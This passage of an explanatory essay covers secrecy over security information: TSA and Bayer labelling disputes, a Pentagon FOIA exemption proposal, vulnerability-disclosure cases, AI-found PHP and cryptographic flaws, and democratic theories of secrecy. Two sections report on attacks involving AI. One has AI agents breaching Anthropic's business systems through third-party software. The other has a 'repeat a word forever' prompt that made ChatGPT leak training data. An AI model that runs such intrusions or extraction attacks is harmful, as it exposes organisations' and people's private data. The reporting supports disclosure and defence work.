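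The admission makes this a clear case of concealment, since the company chose secrecy at least partly to avoid embarrassment. Few of the government cases have such direct evidence. But Buckner did not volunteer the admission. When he testified, the subcommittee already had company documents, including the lawyer's instruction. Without a subpoena or a similar demand from Congress, outsiders would have seen only a company complying cautiously with an unfamiliar law.

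Stupak also listed missing evidence. Bayer had removed and destroyed the damaged blast blanket, its air monitors for MIC were not working on the night of the explosion, and its video cameras had been disconnected from the recorder. He thought this pointed to an orchestrated effort. The destruction of the blanket is the most troubling, but the broken monitors and disconnected cameras could equally reflect poor maintenance, and none of this involved the SSI label.

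The Coast Guard reviewed the safety board's planned presentation, and the two agencies settled their disagreements over SSI. The meeting took place on 23 April 2009, two days after the hearing. The board's final report in 2011 found that the company had restarted the unit before it had finished checking a new control system, and that operators had bypassed a safety device. Bayer had meanwhile announced that it would cut the amount of MIC stored at Institute by 80%, and in 2011 it gave up making the chemical there. Its managers had correctly predicted that publicity would bring pressure, although two deaths so close to a tank of MIC might have brought it anyway.

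Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia responded with a bill, the American Communities' Right to Public Information Act, to stop companies and agencies from misusing the label. Congress passed it in October 2009 as part of the annual Homeland Security spending law. It bans using SSI for much the same purposes that the executive order prohibits for classification. It also has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to show why a page was marked. The law does not specify how to treat a company like Bayer, which had both a real security concern and a forbidden motive.

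### The Transportation Security Administration

Staff from both parties wrote the 2014 House report, which grew out of a dispute in July 2011. The Department of Homeland Security had accused Representative Jason Chaffetz, a Republican, of unlawfully publishing sensitive security information (SSI) about security breaches at airports. Andrew Colsky, a former head of the TSA office that handles the label, reviewed the presentation in question and thought it might not qualify as SSI, because it contained only totals that would be of no use to an enemy and other facts that were already public.

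Colsky told investigators that senior officials had put "extreme pressure" on his office to label information about body scanners that was merely embarrassing or that they did not want critics to have. He also said lawyers and staff in the TSA's public-records office had told him the chief counsel would hide embarrassing material behind an exemption because requesters would find it costly to challenge. Much of his account was second-hand, and he had lost several quarrels with his superiors.

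Emails support him in one case. In 2009 several news organisations requested a video of Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint, and the SSI office found nothing in it that needed protection. A senior security official objected. The TSA's chief counsel suggested a meeting and, the same day, asked how quickly staff could "mask the pat-down". The agency released the video with that part blurred. Colsky wrote that nothing in the blurred part seemed to be SSI, though he accepted that the concern about revealing what all the cameras in the area could see was "worth considering". The emails show that officials overrode the office without a clear reason, but they do not establish the officials' motive.

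The TSA also released information that its own experts wanted to protect. Its press office told reporters that air marshals had been aboard particular flights. It posted body-scanner images on the agency's blog after the SSI office had designated them SSI, while the department withheld 2,000 similar images from the privacy group EPIC. Colsky called the releases "security theater" meant to reassure the public.

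Some of these releases could be defended. Kip Hawley, then the TSA's head, wrote that disclosing the marshals' role in one incident had "real and timely security benefits". Travellers worried about body scanners also had good reason to see what the machines showed, and a few chosen images reveal less than 2,000 would. But the rules required the agency's head to explain in writing any decision to overrule the SSI office, and the staff found that this repeatedly wasn't done. Without those explanations, it is hard to tell whether a release was a considered exception or a public-relations decision.

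The report concluded that the TSA had improperly used SSI to avoid releasing information, although its summary uses the more cautious phrase "possible misuse". It did not estimate how often this happened. It also credited the agency with significant improvements since the investigation began.

Complaints continued after the improvements. In January 2015 John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, published an audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy International Airport with passages that the TSA had made him black out. Roth objected that the weaknesses described were common to many computer systems, and that the TSA had not complained when earlier audits published similar findings. He appealed to the head of the TSA, but the SSI office, which had made the original decision, answered instead. In late 2016 Roth objected to redactions in another airport audit.

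The TSA could reasonably worry about publishing a list of flaws at a named airport. But Roth had read the full text and employed computer security specialists, so he was much better placed than most critics to judge the danger. In the House report, the SSI office had usually resisted pressure from above, but in Roth's dispute the office itself insisted on secrecy.

### Robert MacLean

In July 2003 the TSA warned its air marshals of a possible al-Qaeda hijacking plot. Soon afterwards it sent them a text message cancelling overnight missions, which would have saved money on hotels. The message went to ordinary mobile phones and had no SSI label. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought the decision was dangerous and told a reporter about it. Members of Congress protested, and the department reversed the order and called it a mistake.

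The TSA fired MacLean in 2006 for disclosing SSI, and a few months later issued a formal order declaring that the text message had been SSI all along. The House staff described this as retroactive labelling, but a federal appeals court had found in 2008 that the TSA had only applied the rules already in force when MacLean spoke. The information was clearly sensitive, since a hijacker could use it to choose a flight without marshals. But the TSA's later alarm is hard to credit, because in 2003 it had sent the information over unsecured phones without warning the recipients.

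MacLean argued that whistleblower law protected him. That law excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the government said the SSI rules prohibited his. In January 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean, seven to two. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the rules were not a "law" in this sense because they were regulations written by the TSA itself. He acknowledged the government's concern that such disclosures could endanger the public, but said it was for Congress or the president to address. If the message had been properly classified, MacLean would not have had this defence for telling a reporter.

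### The Pentagon's proposal

A CUI marking does not let an agency refuse a public-records request. Under Obama's order, the marking "shall not have a bearing" on whether the law requires disclosure. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to change this rule for some of its records.

Under the Department of Defense's *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, the Secretary of Defense could withhold a record that met three conditions:

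- It is properly marked as CUI.
- It would reveal vulnerabilities that, if exploited, would probably cause significant disruption or damage to the department's operations or protected programmes.
- The public interest in releasing it does not outweigh the harm to the department.

The secretary would have to explain each decision in writing and give the explanation to anyone who asked. State and local governments that received such records could not release them either, even if their own laws required it.

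The Pentagon says that protections for CUI vary by category, and that a single rule would be simpler and more consistent. It also wants to stop adversaries from learning about weaknesses in American defences. The law does have a gap. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel matters to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington state. Congress then created an exemption for security information about the military's critical infrastructure, but it may not cover other sensitive records. The Pentagon could classify those records, but then contractors and local officials without clearances could not use them.

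Critics say the proposal would grant a much larger power. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* argues that the secretary could meet all three conditions simply by saying they were met. It points out that the proposal lacks the ban on hiding wrongdoing and the end date that apply to classified records. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that everyday paperwork could stay secret longer than classified documents. In *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), about forty organisations gave examples of records marked as CUI, including safety reports on military housing and reviews of contractors' performance.

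The proposal is narrower than some of this criticism suggests. It would not exempt all CUI, and a report on mould in military housing would not obviously reveal a vulnerability that an enemy could exploit. A requester could still sue, and a judge could ask whether the record fitted the definition. The greater problem is the third condition, which weighs the public interest against harm to the department rather than to national security. A report on wasted money or a failed weapon harms the department by making it look bad. If that report also described a technical weakness, the head of the organisation it embarrassed would decide whether to release it.

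The requirement to explain each decision is better than anything in the original SSI rules, but the TSA's record shows that officials can ignore such a duty. The organisations also object that people would have to make a second request to find out why the Pentagon refused their first.

The Pentagon wanted Congress to add the exemption to the annual defence bill. It made a similar request in 2017, for unclassified information on military tactics and rules of engagement, as Nicholas (2017) reported in *FAS*. The organisations say that Congress has rejected such proposals before. In 2026, the armed services committees of both houses sent their versions of the bill forward on 15 June, ten days before the Pentagon's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The exemption's supporters would therefore have needed to add it through a later amendment or in the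 final negotiations between the House and the Senate. POGO (2026), a watchdog group that opposes the exemption, reported on 18 September that those negotiations were about to begin.

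## Who benefits when software flaws are kept secret?

The Pentagon wants to withhold unclassified records about its weaknesses because an adversary could exploit them. Companies make the same argument when researchers find flaws in their software, chips or car locks. They are often right for a few weeks or months, while they prepare a fix. After that, secrecy may protect the company more than its customers, who can't guard against a flaw they don't know about.

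### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Suppose two embassies encode messages by moving each letter forward in the alphabet, and everyone knows the method. The key is a list of random numbers, one for each letter of the message, which they use once and then destroy. With the key 3, 17, 8, 21, the word DAWN becomes GREI. A spy who intercepts GREI cannot work out the message, because the key 3, 23, 12, 24 would have turned DUSK into the same four letters.

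Embassies that encrypt messages with a secret key can pick a new key if the old one leaks. If they relied on a secret method instead, a leak would force them to invent another cipher and retrain every clerk. Engineers call this second approach security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, or what its flaws are, to keep it safe.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires the key to stay secret, and an army may also hide its method as an extra obstacle. The principle doesn't settle what to do when somebody finds a flaw in a system that millions of people already use. The design has then failed his test, but publishing the flaw could help thieves before anyone has repaired it.

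### When does disclosure help attackers more?

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, argued that each saying is right in some conditions. He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

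| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Keep it secret (a convoy's route) | Share it with selected defenders (a flaw with no repair yet) |
| **Helps attackers little** | Disclosure makes little difference (a street map) | Publish it (a flaw that criminals already use) |

Swire asked why secrecy tends to work better for armies than for software. A hidden trap may stop the first soldier who walks into it, but the rest of the army will go round. Secrecy therefore loses value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. It keeps more value if defenders can change the trap between attacks. Someone attacking a popular program can make thousands of attempts with almost no effort and post the successful one online. Secrecy works better for wiretaps, because a target who doesn't know about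 the tap learns nothing about it by making calls.

*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, noted that the model rates these factors only as high or low. It therefore can't decide a close case. The security researcher Dave Aitel attacked Swire's view that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" he asked, contrasting this with the theft of a chair, which its owner would notice. A company that has seen no attacks may therefore be wrong to conclude that its secret is safe.

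Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguished an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive one. A company might lose sales by admitting a flaw even when the admission would make its customers safer. Outsiders cannot tell from the company's silence which motive is behind it.

### Three lawsuits against researchers

In 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found they could rewrite the magnetic stripe on a Boston subway ticket to give it a value of up to $655.36. They planned to explain this at a hackers' conference on 10 August. Two days before the talk, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs the subway, sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

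The students and the agency had already met. EFF, the digital rights group that defended the students, says they voluntarily gave the agency a confidential report on the flaws. The Digital Media Law Project says the students refused to hand over the conference material and supplied a three-page summary. The agency therefore had some reason to worry about what the students would say on stage, especially since they had initially advertised "free subway rides for life".

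A judge ordered the students not to provide any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system, according to the EFF motion against the order. They cancelled the talk. Nine days later another judge, George O'Toole, lifted the order and refused the agency's request for a five-month ban, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008). He thought the law against damaging computers was unlikely to cover an academic talk. The Phoenix notes that he never had to decide whether the ban violated freedom of speech.

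The lawsuit also failed to keep the flaws secret. The conference had already given attendees the slides, and the agency attached the students' confidential report to its public court papers. By December the parties had settled and the students were helping the agency improve its fare system, according to headlines listed on *mbta v anderson*, a page kept by one of the students.

The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold the Mifare Classic, a chip used in London's Oyster travel cards and in many building passes, which relied on a secret cipher with short keys. Researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen worked out the cipher and found a quick way to recover the keys, which let them copy cards. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them publishing. According to Out-Law, the company argued that using the flaw still took expertise, that published attack tools would remove this hurdle, and that some customers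 could not change their systems within months.

The judge refused the injunction on 18 July 2008. He held that freedom of expression covered the article and outweighed NXP's commercial interests, according to SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008). He also attributed any damage to "the production and sale of a chip" with weaknesses rather than to the article, as The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008) reported. The paper appeared that October, about seven months after the university announced the problem. London moved to cards with a stronger chip over the next few years. NXP was right that switching would take longer than a few months, but customers unaware of the flaw would have had no reason to switch.

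Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two Dutch colleagues broke Megamos Crypto, the system in a car key that allows the engine to start. Volkswagen sued in England to protect confidential information. The researchers had extracted the secret algorithm from software sold online, and Volkswagen argued that the software's makers must have obtained it improperly. The researchers refused to publish an edited version of their paper. In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, which banned publication until trial, as the case note *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* describes.

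The paper came out in August 2015, after a settlement, with one sentence removed. If that sentence was the dangerous part, the paper could have been published without it two years earlier, and both sides share the blame for the delay. Volkswagen still had reason to fear theft, because owners could not fix the chip in their car keys with a download. But car thieves could buy the same software as the researchers, while the injunction kept a full account of the weakness from owners and insurers.

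Nobody appears to have measured whether crime rose after any of these publications. Researchers have faced less risk of prosecution since 2022, when the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue them.

### Coordinated disclosure

Most researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes after the fix is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which relays reports between finders and makers, allows 45. The deadline stops a maker from delaying the fix indefinitely while its customers are unaware of the flaw.

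In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested whether companies fix software flaws faster when the flaws are public. Using flaws from the early 2000s, they compared how soon companies fixed public flaws with how soon they fixed those still private, allowing for differences such as severity. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Flaws were not made public at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

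The study is old, and most software now updates itself over the internet. More recent figures come from Project Zero, which reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Makers fixed 93% of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Companies can usually meet the deadline, then, but it's unclear whether the deadline caused the improvement, because Project Zero had no comparison group without one.

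### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws and turn them into attacks. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, contained two serious flaws for more than a decade. Because of one, a server that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server without a password.

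The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that one of PHP's own developers saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. No outsider had set a deadline, because the flaw had been found internally. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure". Whittaker offers a kinder explanation in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026), which is that the flaws went unfixed because they seemed unexploitable. The foundation's account is more credible because it is less flattering to the foundation.

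In the summer of 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI models. A Calif researcher reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to attack it on 24 August. Three groups had reported the flaw within two weeks, after the public had missed it for years.

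The developers, the finders and close to 100 software suppliers then kept quiet for ten weeks while they prepared a fix. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they feared how fast AI models could build attacks once the details were public. On 16 October a researcher told the software supplier Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that this hint was enough for his company to find the flaw that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt.

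The secret began to leak on 20 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' catalogue numbers spread online and that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published fixed software more than six hours before that release, so anyone could compare it with the old version to work out the flaw while most PHP users still had no fix.

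Lorenc said that other suppliers had confirmed attacks in the wild, which the rules accept as a reason to publish early. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, replied that they had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit". Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that someone is always probing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fix. That makes Lorenc's alarm understandable, but it does not show that an attack succeeded.

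Many sites went offline for the day as a precaution, and the feared wave of break-ins largely did not happen. The ten weeks of silence probably helped, since suppliers had repairs ready. But the security firm Cisco Talos estimates that about half of vulnerable systems may never be repaired, mostly because they run versions that PHP no longer updates (cited in Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The owners of those systems needed the publicity most, because they have to upgrade or shut down. In November the developers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed an earlier repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

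### The withheld cryptographic discoveries

A weakness in a cipher's mathematics takes much longer to fix than a programming error, because everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to another. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, still urged operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

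The agencies did not name the affected systems. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

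On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises what the companies withheld, including their methods and the dates of discovery. Each company intends to switch its own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027.

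Withholding the method of attack is easy to justify, because defenders can replace a cipher without knowing how to break it. Withholding the names of the ciphers is harder to justify, since a bank with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first. But if a vague hint about PHP was enough for Chainguard's model, the name of a cipher might be enough for an attacker's. Attackers may also infer where to look from public responses to the flaws. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one widely used kind of certificate key in March 2027, though Google could have other reasons for the change.

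In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic, and that replacing equipment in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to explain the problem to the public instead of the NSA.

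The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for spying, and Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers had obtained and published the NSA's tool, and others built it into WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals that May. There is no public evidence that the NSA is exploiting the 2026 discoveries.

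The dispute now extends to future research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for resuming it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that technology companies and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. If researchers in other countries can make the same discoveries, a halt in the United States would mainly delay the people who would report them.

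### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral's founders are former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, and the startup sells AI security tools to companies and the government. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for what they find.

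Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post obtained, says the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning that ordinary business software could endanger the most sensitive American technology. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

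Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), drawing on the Post, gives the most detailed report of Anthropic's account. Anthropic said Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside products. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access that day. By its account, the agents saw some business contacts and account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done.

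Much of the two accounts is compatible, since twelve hours could be the time the successful attempt took after several days of failure. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read the report at the Post's request, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but said most companies face the same risk. Outsiders have not seen the records that would show whether Cathedral broke the rules. Each side has a commercial reason to prefer its version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic depends on customers' trust. Both agree that the access has ended, so a full technical account would now carry much less risk.

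### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI models also have flaws, and the people who find them often have nowhere to report them. In 2023 researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later, following the usual deadline in software security.

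*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a routine process for reporting flaws in AI systems. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report with enough detail for developers to reproduce the problem. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed published rules. A shared clearing house would pass each report to every company it might affect, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. At present, developers mostly choose which flaws to describe in their published safety documents.

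The publication deadline is the hardest part of the system to apply to AI models. A software company can often correct the faulty line of code, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one harmful request may find that a reworded version still works. If publication had to wait for a complete repair, it might never happen. Developers also can't correct copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues argued for the system but did not test it, so nobody yet knows how much it would speed up repairs.

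### How long should a flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw secret weakens with time, because somebody else may find it. The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly. In the first column, attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each month, and in the second, AI has raised that chance to 20%.

| Length of silence | Chance attackers have found it, at 1% a month | At 20% a month |
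|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 5% |
| Three months | 3% | 49% |
| Two years | 21% | 99.5% |

If attackers have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each month, keeping it secret for three months carries little risk and gives the software's maker time to prepare a repair. If the chance is 20%, even a 90-day deadline looks too long, and after two years attackers almost certainly know about the flaw while users remain exposed. AI can also speed up repairs, but it makes publishing a flaw before it is repaired more dangerous, so shortening every deadline would not be enough.

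To justify a short delay, a company has to show that it is working on a repair and that publishing now would help attackers more than users. To justify indefinite silence, it must also show that others are unlikely to find the flaw and that users could do nothing useful if they knew. PHP's developers could have argued for a short delay in 2024, when they had no repair to offer, but not for a two-year delay while they were unable to choose one. OpenAI and Anthropic can now argue for delaying publication of their cryptographic methods, and a natural time to publish them would be when the affected ciphers are replaced.

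## What may an institution legitimately keep secret?

There is little reason to hide a software flaw once users have installed the fix, but many official secrets have no such end point, and officials can nearly always describe some harm that disclosure might do. Since 1995, two groups of experts have written general rules on which secrets a government may keep, and philosophers have asked whether citizens can agree to secrets they never see.

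In a hypothetical case, a military transport plane crashes and kills its crew. One page of the air force's accident report gives the frequency of the plane's new radar, which an enemy could use to jam the radar. Another page records that mechanics skipped a required engine inspection.

### The Johannesburg Principles

In October 1995, 36 experts in international law, security and human rights agreed on a set of principles at the invitation of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns against censorship. Under the resulting *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (ARTICLE 19, 1996), secrecy must have the "genuine purpose and demonstrable effect" of protecting a country against force or the threat of force. Secrecy is illegitimate if its real purpose is to spare a government embarrassment or hide its wrongdoing. The government must prove that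 disclosure poses a serious threat and that it has chosen the least restrictive protection, and an independent reviewer must be able to read what it withholds.

The government must show both purpose and effect, so a requester can win without proving anyone's motive. Such proof is very difficult under the American ban on concealment. If enemies already knew the radar's frequency, the air force could not lawfully hide it, even if its reasons were honest.

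The wording works less well when secrecy protects both a country and an official's reputation. It condemns secrecy whose purpose *or* effect is to prevent embarrassment. Taken literally, this could rule out many legitimate secrets, since most reports of a military failure embarrass somebody.

The Johannesburg Principles are not binding law, but UN experts often cite them, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *The Johannesburg Principles and freedom of expression*.

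### The Tshwane Principles

The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* explains that the Johannesburg text set only broad standards, without the detail lawmakers needed. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres consulted more than 500 experts and then wrote a longer version with help from the initiative, a legal advocacy group. They issued it in Tshwane, the South African municipality that includes Pretoria, as the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2013).

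The Tshwane Principles list what a government may withhold: current defence plans, weapons and other military systems, specific measures to protect territory and infrastructure, intelligence sources and methods, and security information that another government supplied in confidence. The radar frequency fits this list, but the skipped inspection does not.

Another list covers information that governments should normally publish, such as the rules on surveillance, the budgets of security agencies, and threats to public safety. Even on security grounds, a government may never withhold information about gross human rights violations or keep a prison secret. Under these rules, the United States would have had to say where the CIA held Abu Zubaydah, whatever it had promised the host government.

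The ban also covers information relevant to *suspected* violations, so an agency could not escape it by having its own lawyers declare its conduct lawful. But accusations are easy to make, so someone independent would have to decide which were serious enough to justify opening secret files.

The drafters also changed the rule on embarrassment. Secrecy is now illegitimate if its "real purpose or primary impact" is to protect something other than national security. The air force could therefore hide the radar frequency even if doing so also spared a general embarrassment. The word "primary" also makes the rule easier to evade, because an official can claim that avoiding embarrassment was only a minor consideration.

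A company may claim national security only if a public body responsible for security authorises or confirms the claim, so Bayer would have needed official approval for the security markings on its 2,000 pages. A company can still call the same material a trade secret.

No government has to follow the Tshwane Principles, and several of the organisations that wrote them campaign for open government. The text is best read as a demanding standard from one side of the argument, though the drafters accepted that much military and intelligence information should stay secret.

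### Harm, public interest and time

The harm test requires "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm", so the air force must say what would happen if it published a passage, how likely that is, and how bad it would be. It could answer that an enemy who knew the radar frequency would probably jam the radar and shoot down planes. The only harm it could claim from disclosing the skipped inspection is that an enemy might think less of its mechanics, which is not significant enough to meet the test.

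The air force may not withhold the whole report because of one page. It has to black out the frequency and release the rest.

Some information is both dangerous and important, so the Tshwane Principles also require the risk of harm to outweigh the public interest in disclosure. The public interest is greater if the information reveals a danger to health or safety, or helps people hold officials responsible. Potential embarrassment is not a reason for either secrecy or disclosure. The government must also consider whether it could reduce the harm, even if that costs money. If the air force could change the radar's frequency in a month, it would have a good reason to keep the current frequency secret for a month, but not for ten years.

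The table adds a harder passage to the invented report.

| Passage | Harm from publishing it | Public interest | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar's frequency | An enemy could jam the radar | Low, because the radar did not cause the crash | Secret until the air force changes the frequency or retires the radar |
| The skipped inspection | Very little | High, because it may explain the deaths | Publish now |
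| The same engine fault has grounded half the fleet | An enemy would know how few planes can fly | High, because other crews are in danger | Warn the crews and publish the fault now, but withhold the number of grounded planes until the repairs are done |

The last passage shows the limits of the method. Nobody has a common unit for comparing a family's need to know with a small chance of losing a battle, so two honest reviewers could disagree. They would also depend on the air force for their estimate of the danger.

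A time limit forces officials to justify secrecy again. Under the Tshwane Principles, they must name a date or event that ends the secrecy, and the law should set a normal maximum period. Only a different decision-maker can extend secrecy past that maximum, and only in exceptional circumstances. Ending secrecy at an event such as the radar's retirement matches the period of danger better than a fixed number of years, but an air force could keep one old radar flying indefinitely, so the rule also needs a final date.

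### Can citizens agree to secrets they cannot see?

In a democracy, even a secret that passes these tests raises a problem, because citizens cannot approve a particular secret without learning it. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) proposes that citizens should at least be able to debate the policy of secrecy, even if they cannot see what it hides.

A legislature could, for instance, debate a rule that lets the air force withhold the frequencies of radars in use. Nobody would need to mention a frequency. If the air force asked to withhold all records of any plane that carried such a radar, critics could point out that this would also hide skipped inspections.

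Thompson's requirement works only if the rule is specific. Voters might well accept a public rule that "officials may withhold whatever would damage national security," but they would learn almost nothing from it about which records they were giving up. Officials could use a public debate on a rule this vague to excuse nearly any secret.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) explains how citizens could make secrecy democratic by agreeing to it in advance. They decide what kinds of things officials may hide and judge the results later. He thinks this reasoning fails when citizens do not know that there is anything to judge.

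Pozen builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep if they have no idea. If the air force tells the dead crew's families that it has an accident report but will not release it, the report is a shallow secret. If it tells them that the plane hit bad weather and that nobody investigated, the report is a deep secret. The families can demand the report or sue for it only if they know it exists.

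Most government secrets fall between these extremes, so Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what kinds of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a CIA assassination plot would make the secret shallower even if the public never heard of it, because the lawyers have different duties from CIA officers and might object.

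Pozen also thinks officials who keep a deep secret have little basis for believing the public would approve. They could find out only by telling more people, which would make the secret shallower. He thinks officials can rarely justify deep secrecy, though he does not claim that it always turns out badly.

Sometimes even a hint that a secret exists could get people killed. The Claremont Review of Books, reviewing a book by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, cites the "Canadian caper", the operation to get American diplomats out of Iran after the 1979 revolution. If Iranian officials had learned only that Washington was hiding something about missing diplomats, they might have started searching. Most of the need for such deep secrecy ended once the diplomats were safe, which makes it easier to defend than deep secrecy that continues indefinitely.

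A shallow secret can also hide wrongdoing, a problem Condon thinks scholars have neglected. The widows in *Reynolds* knew all along that the Air Force had an accident report. Knowing this let them go to court, but it did not get them the report.

Pozen admits that a secret's depth also depends on how one describes it. Everyone knows that air forces test radars and that planes crash, and an official could argue from this that almost nothing is a deep secret. Pozen answers by asking what citizens could reasonably have expected, which might include the air force hiding a radar frequency but not inventing a storm.

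### Sagar's doubt about overseers

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that a court or a panel of experts could be relied on to read the secrets and report any abuse, because these overseers would also have to operate in secret.

Sagar considers an independent body that decides which secrets the president must share with Congress. Its members would need to know whether a president who withheld a secret was hiding a crime or protecting a delicate negotiation from a legislator who might leak it. They would also have to weigh openness against security, and their own values would influence the result. Politicians would eventually try to control such a powerful body, and citizens could not tell whether they had succeeded. After Edward Snowden revealed secret surveillance programmes in 2013, critics questioned the secret court that had approved them.

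In *Secrets and Leaks*, his review of Sagar's book, Aftergood (2014) responded that the interagency appeals panel completely overturned 27% of the classification decisions it reviewed between 1996 and 2012, and partly overturned another 41%. He also pointed to a law Congress passed in 1992, which led agencies to declassify millions of pages about President Kennedy's assassination, often over their own objections. These were not typical secrets, but the overseers clearly did more than approve whatever agencies wanted.

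Sagar is right that citizens cannot fully check an overseer at the time, but they can do so later if the files are opened. If a panel let the air force hide the page about the skipped inspection, historians could find out and report it. If Sagar's doubt became a reason to have no overseers, the air force would be the only judge of its own report and could keep anything in it secret.

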